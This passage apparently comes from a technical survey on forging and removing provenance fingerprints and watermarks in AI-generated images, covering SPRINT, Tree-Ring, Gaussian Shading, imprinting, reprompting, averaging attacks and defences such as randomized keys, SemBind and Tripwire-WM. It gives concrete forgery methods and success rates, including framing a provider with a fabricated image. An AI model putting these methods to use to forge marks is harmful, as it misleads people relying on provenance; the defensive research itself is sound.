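A forger could know more than Yao and Juarez assumed. Their substitute classifier learned from raw pixels and did not reproduce any of the fingerprint calculations. If the defender published the fingerprint calculation and hid only the classifier's weights, the forger could run the same calculation and train a new classifier on its output. For Giudice21, whose calculation has an exact gradient, only the small classifier at the end would then be unknown. The forgery rate would probably lie between the 14.0% for a substitute and the 98.9% for a direct attack, so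 the last column of the table may understate the danger when the calculation is public.

Marra19a shows how much forgery depends on an accurate gradient. A forger with Marra19a's classifier and a smooth formula for its denoising step succeeded 97.9% of the time. With the same classifier but a trained imitation of that step, the forger succeeded 4.5% of the time. The success rate for removal fell less, from 100% to 41%, because removal only requires moving the image out of its current region.

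On average, the fingerprints of diffusion models and variational autoencoders were harder to remove but easier to forge than those of GANs. Yao and Juarez suggest that images from some generators occupy an isolated region of the classifier's input space, which is easy to leave but hard to enter. An average over all 12 targets can therefore understate the risk to a particular company.

### Hiding part of a public fingerprint

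A defender can keep a public fingerprint and hide which parts of it the verification model uses. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) tried this with detectors of edited photographs. The defender trains the detector on a random subset of the available features, and an attacker who does not know the subset designs the attack against a detector that uses them all. Chen and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this makes the detector much more secure with little loss of accuracy.

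Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, applied the idea to features learned by a neural network. The network computed 1,728 features for each image patch. The defender used a secret key to select some of these features and trained a new classifier on them. The attacks altered edited images until the original network classified them as unedited. Barni and colleagues then tested whether the new classifier still classified them as edited, averaging the results over 50 random selections of features.

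In one test, the classifier had to recognise resized images after an attack of up to ten gradient steps.

| Features used | Accuracy without attack | Attacked images still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,728 | 98.0% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 97.8% | 13.7% |
| 30 | 97.0% | 43.4% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 61.6% |

Using fewer features made transfer less likely, but 44% of the attacks still succeeded against a secret set of ten. In other tests, hiding the selection added nothing because retraining the classifier was enough. With images smoothed by a median filter and attacked by PGD, a retrained classifier using all the features recognised 81.9% of them, compared with 80.6% for a secret set of ten.

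The attackers in these tests did not know about the secret selection, and their changes were usually too small to see. Because the network that calculates the features is public, an attacker who knew about the selection could try to make all 1,728 features resemble those of an unedited image. If that worked, every selection of features would also look unedited, and the attacker would not need to guess the key. To prevent this, the defender has to hide what the network learns to predict, not just which of its outputs are used.

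### How SPRINT hides the task

SPRINT, short for Secret Pixel Reconstruction fingerprinting, does this by training networks to predict pixel values at secret places. The verifier works in three steps:

1. Choose the coordinates. The verifier feeds a master key and the name of generator *j* into HMAC-SHA256, which returns a separate key for that generator. This key seeds a random number generator, which selects 32 of the 196,608 coordinates (one for each colour value of each pixel in an image of 256 by 256). Call this set *S*ⱼ.
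2. Train a network *R*ⱼ on images from generator *j* to predict the values at *S*ⱼ.
3. Run every generator's network on the image in question, and name the generator whose network has the lowest error.

For an image *x*, let *x*ᵢ be the value at coordinate *i* and *R*ⱼ,ᵢ(*x*) the prediction for it. The error and the verdict are

$$e_j(x)=\frac1{32}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big(R_{j,i}(x)-x_i\big)^2,\qquad \hat j(x)=\arg\min_j e_j(x).$$

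Training *R*ⱼ minimises the average of *e*ⱼ over images from generator *j*.

In an earlier version of SPRINT, the network received the whole image, including the values it had to predict, but averaged its features over all positions before making predictions. This made it hard to copy a value from a particular place, so the network had to rely on how the parts of that generator's images usually fit together. Its predictions were less accurate for images from other sources.

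To forge an image from generator *t*, the forger has to lower *e*ₜ below every other generator's error. The gradient of the error is

$$\nabla e_t(x)=\frac1{16}\sum_{i\in S_t}\big(R_{t,i}(x)-x_i\big)\big(\nabla R_{t,i}(x)-u_i\big),$$

where *u*ᵢ is a vector with a 1 at coordinate *i* and 0 everywhere else. The forger can bring the predictions closer to the secret values or the secret values closer to the predictions. Either way, the direction depends on whether each prediction is too high or too low, and a forger who doesn't know *S*ₜ cannot calculate these differences.

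#### What a guessed key has in common with the real one

A forger who knows how SPRINT works could choose a key, train networks on the coordinates it selects, and attack those. Each of the forger's 32 coordinates has a 32-in-196,608 chance of being among the real ones, so the average number in common is

$$\frac{32\times 32}{196{,}608}\approx 0.005.$$

About 99.5% of guessed keys share no coordinate with the real one.

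The forger doesn't need the exact coordinates, because neighbouring pixels in a picture of a face usually have similar values, and the three colour values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. If a network predicts too dark a value for one point on a cheek, it will probably do the same a few pixels away, so the two points contribute similar terms to the gradient. With randomly chosen positions, about four or five of the 32 secret coordinates would have a guessed coordinate within ten pixels.

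The forger could also use more than 32 positions. A substitute that predicts the colours at every eighth pixel in each direction would cover 1,024 positions, and every secret coordinate would be within six pixels of one of them. The substitute would not give extra weight to the secret coordinates, but this approach resembles Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet, which worked against many possible secrets at once.

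Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, analyses a simplified version of the problem. A forger chooses *b* of *d* coordinates and succeeds if at least τ of them belong to a secret set of *k*. Without any queries, the chance of success is at most

$$\binom b\tau\left(\frac kd\right)^\tau.$$

With SPRINT's numbers, a forger who chooses 32 coordinates and needs two to be right succeeds at most 13 times in a million. This bound is useful only if the forger can alter just a few coordinates. PGD alters the whole image, so *b*, the number of altered coordinates, equals *d*, the total number. The bound then exceeds 1 and no longer limits the forger's chance of success. Yao warns that the model does not literally describe any deployed verifier.

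### SPRINT's results

SPRINT correctly identified the generator of 99.17% of unaltered images from 12 different face generators. It was almost as accurate, at 98.83%, on six closely related versions of the GAN StyleGAN2. Attackers using guessed keys succeeded at removal 0.54% of the time and at forgery 0.10% of the time.

A forgery rate of one in a thousand corresponds to an effective key length of about ten bits, even though there are about 2⁴⁴⁵ ways to choose 32 coordinates from 196,608. An attacker could not try them all but does not need to, because roughly one guess in a thousand is good enough.

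The evidence comes only from faces, and SPRINT may be much less accurate on varied images. The earlier version tried to distinguish Stable Diffusion 2.1 from its predecessors, using a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine images. It wrongly accepted fewer than 5% of the predecessors' images when they all came from one detailed prompt about a Japanese café, but more than 80% when the prompts varied. At that rate, a forger would rarely need to alter an older model's images to get them accepted.

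SPRINT also needs a trained network for every generator it can identify, so it suits an auditor checking a few known models better than someone tracing images from the open internet. In a test that included sources outside its list but no active attacker, SPRINT still separated known from unknown generators well, with an AUROC of 99.30%.

### Secret weights compared with a secret task

Comparing SPRINT with a direct attack on a public method exaggerates the value of a secret task. Direct forgery succeeded 99.6% of the time against Wang20, almost a thousand times SPRINT's rate of 0.10%. But the direct attacker had Wang20's weights, while the attacker in the SPRINT test had neither SPRINT's weights nor its coordinates. Without access to Wang20, forgers succeeded 5.7% of the time. A secret task can account for at most the remaining 57-fold difference.

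The other public methods with at least 90% accuracy had forgery rates of 11% to 14% through a substitute, more than 110 times SPRINT's. Marra19a's rate was only five times SPRINT's, and no forgery succeeded against Song24-RGB, so a secret task is not the only way to stop transferred forgeries. But these two methods misidentify about a third of unaltered images, while SPRINT identifies almost all of them correctly.

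Removal gives a clearer comparison because an attacker does not have to hit one of 11 targets. Substitutes removed Wang20's fingerprint 78% of the time, about 145 times the rate for SPRINT with guessed keys.

These ratios still do not isolate the effect of secrecy, because they come from separate experiments and SPRINT is a different kind of verifier. SPRINT relies on small errors in reconstructing pixels. Marra19a also uses what is left after an imperfect reconstruction, and it resists attacks based on substitute classifiers without any secret task. SPRINT might therefore resist them fairly well even if its coordinates were public and only its weights were secret.

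The earlier version's developers made a more direct comparison by attacking three verifiers in the same way. For each attack, they trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish one StyleGAN2 generator's images from those of a closely related generator, then used this substitute classifier to forge the first generator's images.

| Verifier | Its task | Forgery rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 classifier | Public | 100% |
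| Published fingerprinting method | Public | 100% |
| Early version of SPRINT | Secret | 0% |

The forgeries that fooled the public verifiers looked the same as the originals and took between 1 and 13 steps on average. None fooled the secret verifier within 500 steps, even though the attacker could change pixels by up to 0.5, which is a very large change. The comparison is uneven because the attacker's substitute model had learned the same task as the public verifiers. A fairer test of the secret verifier would have used a substitute trained to reconstruct pixels, as in the later test with guessed keys.

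The best way to isolate the effect of secrecy is to reveal some of SPRINT's coordinates and keep everything else the same. Attackers did better as more coordinates were revealed, even though the design of the networks stayed the same, so the secrecy of the task contributes to SPRINT's resistance.

#### How good a substitute has to be

A theorem by Yao gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that for every image the forger could submit, the substitute's score differs from the real verifier's by at most η, with scores running from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the forger's search falls short of the substitute's highest possible score by α on average. Then

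$$\text{average score of the forgeries}\;\ge\;\text{best white-box average}-2\eta-\alpha.$$

The error η counts twice because the substitute may score the best forgery too low and the forger's chosen one too high. If a white-box attack could reach an average of 0.95, an attack using a substitute with η = 0.05 and α = 0.02 would reach at least 0.83.

An offline forger cannot measure η, and the theorem guarantees nothing once η reaches 0.5. A large η does not make the verifier safe, because two networks can give quite different scores and still respond similarly to changes in an image. SPRINT relies on keeping the forger from finding a good substitute, and this theorem cannot show that SPRINT does so.

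### When part of the key leaks

An ordinary cryptographic key typically remains useful if a few of its bits leak. SPRINT's protection declines more gradually, because each coordinate the forger knows helps them forge the watermark.

Suppose generator B's network misses each of its 32 secret values by 25 brightness levels on a picture from generator A, which gives an error of 25² = 625. The error of A's network is 500. The forger wants to make B's error lower and can change each value by 6 levels. A substitute trained on B's images to predict the leaked values can indicate which way to move them. If the predictions themselves stay the same, each leaked coordinate's squared error falls from 625 to 19² = 361. After *m* leaks, B's error is

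$$625-\frac{m}{32}(625-361)=625-8.25\,m.$$

The forgery succeeds once *m* reaches 16. A forger who can also influence B's predictions would need fewer leaks, and one who knows some of A's coordinates could raise A's error at the same time.

A forger who had found all 32 coordinates used by the earlier version of SPRINT would not have needed to guess their order. The error is a sum over the coordinates and is the same in any order, so the forger could train a substitute with them in any order and attack its error. SPRINT's developers had argued that the order was a second defence, because guessing it could take about 10³⁵ attempts. SPRINT now sorts the coordinates, so a forger who knows the set also knows the order.

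SPRINT derives its keys with HMAC-SHA256, so one generator's leaked key reveals nothing practical about the others unless an attacker can break that function. However, a forger who wants to frame one company may need only that company's coordinates. A leaked master key would reveal the coordinates for every generator.

The defender can replace a leaked key more easily than with an embedded watermark, because the pictures contain no mark and a new set of networks can still identify old ones. But the defender has to retrain a network for each affected generator, and training the largest one for Stable Diffusion took about 240 hours on a graphics processor.

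#### What no secret can protect

If a forger can make one generator's images statistically indistinguishable from another's, no verifier that sees only the images can separate them, however well it keeps its secrets. Yao gives the exact limit. Let *P* be the distribution of genuine images from the target generator, and let *Q* be any distribution that the forger can produce by editing images from another source. For a verifier *f* that returns a score between 0 and 1,

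$$\max_f\Big(\mathbb E_P[f]-\max_Q\mathbb E_Q[f]\Big)=\min_Q\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. If the minimum distance between genuine and forged images were 0.2, a verifier that accepted 95% of genuine images would have to accept at least 75% of the best forgeries. Yao calculated this limit exactly only for small artificial examples, so we don't know how close SPRINT or any other method comes to it on real images.

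SPRINT's more immediate weakness may be repeated attempts. None of the attacks on SPRINT queried the detector, so the 0.10% rate applies to a forger who has seen no earlier verdicts. If each new guess had an independent 0.10% chance of passing, a forger who could submit about 700 versions and see the verdicts would have an even chance of finding one that passes, without learning any of the coordinates.

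## Copying a watermark without modelling the classifier

Hiding a verification model's weights or task makes it hard for a forger to work out which images the model will accept. But anyone with a genuine marked image already has one that it accepts, and a forger who can copy the mark from that image to another doesn't need a substitute for the verifier. Souček and colleagues did this with marks added to finished images. Their method could not handle marks like Tree-Ring, which shape a generated picture from the start, but other methods can copy those.

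### Watermarks in the starting noise

A latent diffusion model works on a compressed version of an image, called a latent. It starts from a latent of pure random noise, and a network removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the text prompt. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. Tree-Ring and a related scheme, Gaussian Shading, change only the starting noise.

Tree-Ring places its rings in the frequencies of the noise. Gaussian Shading hides a message, such as a user's ID number. It repeats the message many times, encrypts the copies with a standard cipher, and uses each encrypted bit to set the sign of one number in the noise. Encrypted bits look random, so the noise looks ordinary to anyone without the key.

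To check an image, the defender compresses it and runs the denoising backwards. At each step the network splits the current latent into an estimate of the clean latent, *ẑ*₀, and an estimate of the noise, *ε̂*. The defender then recombines them with slightly more noise:

$$z_{t+1}=\sqrt{a_{t+1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-a_{t+1}}\,\hat\varepsilon,$$

where the numbers *a* fall from almost 1 to almost 0 over the steps. The estimates belong to step *t*, but they change little from one step to the next. The defender doesn't know the original prompt and uses an empty one. For Tree-Ring, the defender then measures how far the recovered frequencies are from the expected rings. For Gaussian Shading, the defender decrypts the signs and takes a majority vote over the copies of each bit.

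Only the last part of this check uses a secret. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone can recover the noise with a different diffusion model, although the error is larger when the two models are less alike. Both schemes tolerate a lot of error. Suppose Gaussian Shading repeats each bit 64 times and a forger's model recovers only 60% of the signs correctly. If the errors are independent, the majority vote still gets about 95% of the message bits right.

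### Imprinting and reprompting

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) turned this into two attacks in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*. Each attack needs one marked image and a proxy, which is any diffusion model the forger can run.

In reprompting, the forger recovers the starting noise from the marked image and uses it to generate a different image with the proxy. The new image can show anything the proxy can generate, and it carries the original user's mark.

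Imprinting puts the mark on an existing picture, such as a real photograph. The forger recovers the marked noise *z̃*_w as before, compresses the photograph to a latent *z*_c, and looks for a change δ that minimises

$$\big\lVert I(z_c+\delta)-\tilde z_w\big\rVert_2,$$

where *I* runs the proxy backwards. Decoding *z*_c + δ gives a photograph that seems to have grown out of the marked noise.

Müller and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy against four other generators. The table shows how often the real detector accepted the forgeries, at a false-positive rate of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring. In the "best of" columns, the forger made several versions of each image and needed only one to pass.

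| Generator | Gaussian Shading: imprinting | Reprompting, one try | Reprompting, best of 9 | Tree-Ring: imprinting | Reprompting, one try | Reprompting, best of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 retrained on anime | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| SDXL | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 93% | 100% | 84% | 88% | 99% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 66% | 88% | 23% | 13% | 35% |

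The detector also attributed the Gaussian Shading forgeries to the intended victim, out of 100,000 users. This makes the attack more dangerous than that of Saberi and colleagues, who blended photographs with a watermarked noise image. Müller and colleagues note that a forger would have to request that noise image from the provider, so a watermark that identifies the user would identify the forger.

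Substitute classifiers did much worse than copying on the same watermarks. Müller and colleagues trained one on 7,500 marked images and 7,500 real photographs, and it failed even to remove either mark. Gaussian Shading uses a fresh key for every image, so a classifier has no common pattern to learn. Copying still works because the forger doesn't have to separate the mark from the rest of the noise.

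Imprinting changes a picture more than the earlier attacks did. The typical change was about 17 brightness levels after 20 optimisation steps and 25 after 150, compared with 3 to 7 for the preference model. Much of the change comes from slight shifts in edges, which are hard to notice in most pictures but can spoil small faces and lettering. The forger can protect those areas with a mask.

Müller and colleagues compared the forgeries with genuine marked images that had undergone ordinary damage, such as compression or added noise, and found that the scores overlapped. Any threshold strict enough to exclude the forgeries would also reject many damaged but genuine images.

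### How similar the forger's model has to be

Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, repeated the imprinting attack while testing a watermark that comes with a cryptographic proof. With 100 pairs of images and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector accepted 92% of Tree-Ring forgeries after 50 steps and 97% after 100 or 150. It accepted every Gaussian Shading forgery. This confirms that the attack works, but in an easier setting, because the forger and the defender both used Stable Diffusion 2.1. In a further test on SDXL, the detector accepted 83% to 91% of Tree-Ring forgeries and every Gaussian Shading forgery.

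Ko and Kim also tested the imprinted images on detectors for six other watermarks, which accepted between 1% and 4% of the images. The attack therefore copies one particular watermark and does not produce images that trigger watermark detectors in general.

FLUX.1 differs more from Stable Diffusion, in both its architecture and how it compresses images, and only 13% of single reprompting attempts fooled its Tree-Ring detector. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 34% of the time. This is close to the 35% in the table, so the extra versions seem to have helped mainly by giving the forger more chances. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that a mismatched proxy always distorts the copied noise and so limits how faithful a forgery can be. According to *Forging Tree-Ring*, the distortion has a regular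 geometric structure, which a defender can look for before checking the watermark.

A secret, unusual generator may therefore give some protection, but training on different data is not enough. Müller and colleagues found that marks also transferred well between models with similar architectures trained from scratch on separate data. How well a mark transferred depended on how similarly the two models compressed images, and many generators use closely related compression methods.

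In *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) forged watermarks using only the part of the proxy that compresses images into latents. One starting noise can produce many pictures, depending on the prompt, and the detector has to trace all of them back to the same mark, so it must accept a whole region of latents. In a preliminary test, a flat boundary perfectly separated the latents of 1,000 marked images from those of 1,000 unmarked images, and moving an unmarked latent across it forged the mark.

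An attacker with a single marked image doesn't know where that boundary is, but can make another picture's latent resemble the marked image's. On the first attempt, this forged 79% to 80% of Tree-Ring marks, at a lenient false-positive rate of 5%, and 97% to 100% of Gaussian Shading marks. Pixels typically changed by about 5 brightness levels, though a few changed by up to about a third of the full range.

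Gaussian Shading's marks were easier to forge than to remove here, although removal is usually easier. At the same setting, Jain and colleagues removed only 11% to 12% of them. They suggest that a mark carrying more information has to spread through more of the noise, so it is easy to copy enough of it and hard to erase it all. Making such a mark more durable may also make it easier to forge.

### Averaging many marked images

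A forger with many images that carry the same mark can copy it without any neural network. Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, average *n* marked images and subtract the average of *n* unmarked ones:

$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^{\text{marked}}-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^{\text{unmarked}}.$$

As the number of images grows, the differences between the pictures cancel out and whatever the marked images share remains. Adding *ŵ* to another picture forges the mark. The unmarked images can be any photographs from the internet. If a pixel varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 60 levels, the leftover error is about 60√(2/*n*), which is 27 levels for 10 images, 8.5 for 100 and 1.2 for 5,000.

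Forgery by averaging images worked on Tree-Ring, even though its mark is supposed to consist of objects and their arrangement. Yang and colleagues found that Tree-Ring also leaves a faint ripple that is nearly the same in every image, and that the ripple alone triggers the detector. Forgeries made from averages of 500 or more images scored in the same range as genuine marked images.

Müller and colleagues repeated the averaging attack with 5,000 images and forged Tree-Ring marks 90% to 100% of the time. The rate was 90% even for FLUX.1, compared with only 23% for imprinting, because averaging doesn't depend on a proxy. But averaging never forged Gaussian Shading. Yang and colleagues had classed Gaussian Shading as a fixed-pattern scheme, which Müller and colleagues attribute to a test that used the same key and nonce (a number that should be new each time) for every image. *SemBind* (2026)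 also describes averaging as largely ineffective against most marks in the starting noise, and treats imprinting and reprompting as the stronger attacks.

### Robust training and leaked identities

The same kind of copying can threaten marks that a trained encoder adds to finished images, especially if each user's message stays the same. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, studied forgers who estimate the difference between a marked image and its original, for example with a blurring filter, and add it to another picture. They compared watermarks trained with and without simulated damage such as noise and compression. The table shows the share of a user's 100 message bits that the decoder read from forgeries made with one marked image.

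| Watermark and pictures | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, varied photographs | 68% | 95% |
| StegaStamp, faces | 83% | 100% |
| HiDDeN, varied photographs | 53% | 63% |
| HiDDeN, faces | 55% | 69% |

If the bits of unmarked images behaved like coin tosses, a defender wanting a false-positive rate of one in a million would require 74 matching bits. On varied photographs, robust training raised the average StegaStamp forgery from below that threshold to far above it. Using 30 images from the same user raised the figure from 95% to 99%. HiDDeN stayed below the threshold in all four cases, consistent with the earlier evidence that its marks depend on the image.

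Zhang and colleagues offer two reasons for the leak. Robust training makes the encoder put more of the message into the difference. It also teaches the decoder to read messages from badly altered images, which helps it read a difference pasted onto another picture. This fits what Qi and colleagues found about robust watermarks.

The forger can also recover the user's message. This requires access to the service that embeds marks, but not to the verifier. For each bit, the forger has the service mark a clean picture with two messages that differ only in that bit, and keeps the message whose changes to the picture look more like the victim's mark. With fewer than 200 requests, this recovered 97% to 98% of the bits from the robust versions of StegaStamp. The forger can then ask the service to embed the recovered message in any picture.

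Zhang and colleagues propose a training penalty on message information left in the difference. The penalty lowered message recovery accuracy for robust StegaStamp to 78–83%. But forgeries made with 30 images still carried 95% of the correct bits, so the penalty would hardly have hindered a forger who copied the mark directly.

### Choosing a key at random for each output

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against forgers who learn a mark from many examples. The provider keeps *r* secret keys and picks one at random for each output. The verifier tests an output against every key and accepts it only if exactly one key is detected. A forger who averages outputs made with different keys learns a mixture of their marks, so the forgery tends to trigger several keys.

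To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1% with four keys, the verifier tests each key at about 0.25%. Suppose a forgery triggers each key independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that it triggers exactly one is

$$r\,p\,(1-p)^{r-1}\le\left(1-\frac1r\right)^{r-1}.$$

With four keys, a forgery passes at most 42% of the time, however many examples the forger has collected. Adding keys lowers this limit only slightly, and never below 37%. The forger reaches the limit only when *p* = 1/*r*. A strong forgery has a higher *p*, so it passes less often. With four keys and *p* = 0.9, it passes only 0.4% of the time.

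Most of the experiments used watermarked text, in which a key makes the language model favour certain words. The forgers trained their own models on thousands of marked texts and tried to produce harmful text that the verifier would accept. Using four keys reduced their success rate from 64–87% to 15–26%. The success rate of another attack, which trained a model to reproduce the watermark directly, fell from 74–82% to 1–6%.

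In a smaller test on Tree-Ring, forgeries made by averaging 200 or more images succeeded 100% of the time against a verifier with one key and 2% of the time against one with four. Averaging only five images succeeded 45% of the time against four keys, probably because some sets came mostly from one key, but those forgeries were visibly damaged. The four-key verifier rejected about 1% of genuine images.

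The defence weakens if the forger can sort the examples by key. Aremu and colleagues gave an attacker texts labelled with their keys and trained a classifier to sort new ones. With 500 labelled texts per key, the classifier was 77% accurate and forgery succeeded 59% of the time. With 5,000, accuracy rose to 92% but forgery success levelled off at 65%, perhaps because sorting errors still mixed in texts with other keys. When the same watermark used a single key, forgery succeeded 75% of the time, so sorting reversed most of the defence's effect.

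Attackers may not need labels. Those who grouped unlabelled texts by similarity succeeded up to 62% of the time against the simplest watermark, which always favours the same words. Keeping the design secret did help protect a more complex watermark. Attackers succeeded 45% of the time if they knew how it worked, but at most 1% of the time with the same number of texts if they did not.

Choosing keys at random does not protect against forgery from a single image, as Aremu and colleagues acknowledge. A faithful copy of one image carries the mark of one key, as the verifier requires. A forgery they made with the method of Müller and colleagues triggered only one of four Tree-Ring keys.

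Hiding the verification model does not help here either, because the copied mark is genuine and even a perfect detector would find it. A stronger secret would not stop the forgery, since Gaussian Shading already uses a sound cipher with a fresh key for each image, and the forger copies the encrypted signs without decrypting them. The verifier does not check whether the mark belongs to the image. Jain and colleagues suggest tying the hidden message to the image's content, as CoverLock does for marks added to finished images.

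## Tripwire-WM: a secret hashing network that checks an image's content

A verifier can reject a copied watermark if it also checks whether the mark belongs to the picture. Tripwire-WM, Wang and colleagues' scheme, does this for marks in a diffusion model's starting noise. A cryptographic key protects the mark, and a secret neural network, *H*, converts the picture's content into a short string of bits, called a hash. A forger therefore has to fool *H* as well as copy the mark.

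### SemBind's private masker

Tripwire-WM builds on SemBind, an earlier defence that also relies on a private network. In SemBind, a public image encoder called DINOv2 converts an image into a list of numbers (an embedding). A small private network, the masker, then converts the embedding into a 1,024-bit code. The defender trains the masker to give similar codes to images from the same prompt, and codes that differ in about half their bits to images from different prompts.

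The defender uses the code to flip some of the signs in the marked noise. The verifier computes the code of the image it receives and flips the signs back. If a forger has moved the noise to a picture of something else, the verifier flips the wrong signs and cannot read the watermark.

The defence works best when the code affects every number in the noise, but this also makes the watermark easier to damage by accident. For the two less robust of its four watermarks, *SemBind* therefore applies the code to only half the numbers. A wrong code then corrupts only about a quarter of the signs, which error correction can sometimes repair. On these two watermarks, the verifier still accepted 25% to 59% of imprinting forgeries and 25% to 51% of reprompting forgeries when the forger used the defender's diffusion model.

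Wang and colleagues also object that forgeries rejected by SemBind look like any unmarked image, so the defender never learns that someone is copying the watermark.

### Storing a hash in the magnitudes

The starting noise of Stable Diffusion 2.1 consists of 16,384 numbers, each with a sign and a magnitude. Tripwire-WM uses an existing watermark to set the signs and stores the hash in the magnitudes, which the existing watermark leaves random. It supports two such watermarks. The first, from Gunn, Zhao and Song's *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, chooses the signs with a pseudorandom error-correcting code (PRC), whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The second, Gaussian Shading++, combines a PRC with the encrypted message of Gaussian Shading. In both, the signs carry a 32-bit serial number that the defender never reuses.

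The serial number and the key determine a reference magnitude *a* for each position. To store a 0, the defender keeps *a*. To store a 1, the defender replaces it with

$$\mathrm{Flip}(a)=F^{-1}\big(1-F(a)\big),$$

where *F*(*a*) is the share of random magnitudes that are below *a*. A magnitude at the 10th percentile (0.126) becomes one at the 90th (1.645), and the reverse. The overall distribution of magnitudes stays exactly the same, so the stored hash neither lowers image quality nor reveals itself. The defender also scrambles the bits with a secret pad derived from the key, so a forger who recovers the noise cannot read the hash.

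The hash has to describe the image, but the defender needs the hash before generating the image. Wang and colleagues solve this by generating two images from the same prompt and signs. *H* computes the hash from the first, a draft, and the defender writes that hash into the noise that produces the second. This works because *H*, like SemBind's masker, learns to give similar hashes to images from the same prompt. Generating the draft increases the time per image from 3 to 6 seconds.

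Recovering noise from an image distorts the magnitudes more than the signs. The hash therefore has only 128 bits, and an error-correcting code spreads these and 24 check bits over all 16,384 positions. The decoder either returns the exact hash or reports failure, except for a chance below five in ten million that it returns a wrong hash.

### The four verdicts

The verifier applies up to three checks:

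1. It recovers the noise and tries to decode the serial number from the signs. If this fails, the verdict is *Unwatermarked*.
2. It regenerates the reference magnitudes from the serial number and the key, then tries to read the stored hash. If it cannot, it tests whether the magnitudes still bear any relation to the reference. If they do, the image is probably genuine but heavily processed, and the verdict is *Unverified*. If they don't, someone has probably replaced them, and the verdict is *Forged*.
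3. If it can read the hash, it runs *H* on the image and compares the two. The verdict is *Watermarked* if they are close enough and *Forged* if they are not.

The verifier accepts an image only if the result is *Watermarked*, and only a *Forged* result alerts the defender. The serial number also identifies the image the forger copied the mark from.

Some bits of the hash are more stable than others, so the comparison weights them. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that bit *j* differs between a draft and the image released from it. The score is

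$$S=\sum_{j\,\text{agree}}\log\big(2(1-p_j)\big)+\sum_{j\,\text{differ}}\log(2p_j).$$

With *p*ⱼ = 0.05, a bit that agrees adds 0.64 and one that differs subtracts 2.30. A bit with *p*ⱼ = 0.5 carries no information, so it adds nothing. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.5% of genuine images pass if their hash is readable. At that threshold, 1.4% of pairs in which the hash and the image came from different prompts also passed. A forger who ignores *H* can therefore expect about one copied mark in 70 to pass, which corresponds to an effective key length of only six bits.

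The test in the second step uses the average of *a* and Flip(*a*), which is the same whichever bit the defender stored. Without this test, a forger could keep the signs, replace the magnitudes and at least avoid an alert. In one such attack, 95.2% of the forgeries would have been *Unverified*. With the test, at most 2.4% were, except when the forger applied Flip to half of the magnitudes, where the figure was 13.6%. None of these attacks made the verifier accept more forgeries than ordinary reprompting did.

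### How well it rejects copied watermarks

Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on images generated from MS-COCO captions, which describe everyday photographs, and from Stable-Diffusion-Prompts (SDP), a set of prompts written for image generators. The table shows how many forgeries the verifier accepted when the forger used the defender's own diffusion model, the most favourable case for copying.

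| Prompts and sign watermark | Reprompting: no defence | SemBind | Tripwire-WM | Imprinting: no defence | SemBind | Tripwire-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, PRC | 95.6% | 16.9% | 1.4% | 99% | 17% | 0% |
| MS-COCO, Gaussian Shading++ | 96.9% | 46.2% | 1.8% | 100% | 55% | 0% |
| SDP, PRC | 92.2% | 38.2% | 13.4% | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| SDP, Gaussian Shading++ | 94.7% | 61.4% | 11.3% | 100% | 43% | 0% |

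The verifier accepted at least 99% of unaltered genuine images. After compression, blurring and other processing, it still accepted at least 85.5% and wrongly reported at most 1% as forged. It flagged about 94% of the reprompting forgeries on MS-COCO, 78% to 82% of those on SDP, and all the imprinting forgeries in the table. But each imprinting figure comes from only 100 images, so the true rate of missed forgeries could be up to 3%.

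Most of the improvement over SemBind seems to come from comparing the hashes directly. When Wang and colleagues replaced *H* with the first 128 bits of SemBind's masker, Tripwire-WM accepted 6% to 7.5% of forgeries on MS-COCO. *H* lowers this rate further by using three public encoders (DINOv2, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) instead of one.

The verifier did clearly worse on SDP, accepting 10.0% to 13.4% of reprompting forgeries across both sign watermarks and both of the forger's diffusion models. About 90% of the prompts used to train *H* were MS-COCO captions, so *H* had less training in telling SDP images apart. SemBind has the same weakness for the same reason. Its codes for different prompts differed in an average of 509 of 1,024 bits for MS-COCO but only 429 for SDP.

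Forgery is also easier when the forgery's prompt resembles the original's. On SDP, the acceptance rate rose from 4% for the tenth of forgeries with the least similar prompts to 24–27% for the tenth with the most similar. The experiments paired prompts without regard to similarity, but a real forger can choose the source image. Someone who wants to blame the provider for a picture of a particular politician in a brawl could first request a picture of an anonymous man in a similar brawl. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that *H* distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so a forgery that keeps the scene and changes the individual will pass. This attack requires no knowledge of *H*. TetherMark addresses this problem by checking individual objects.

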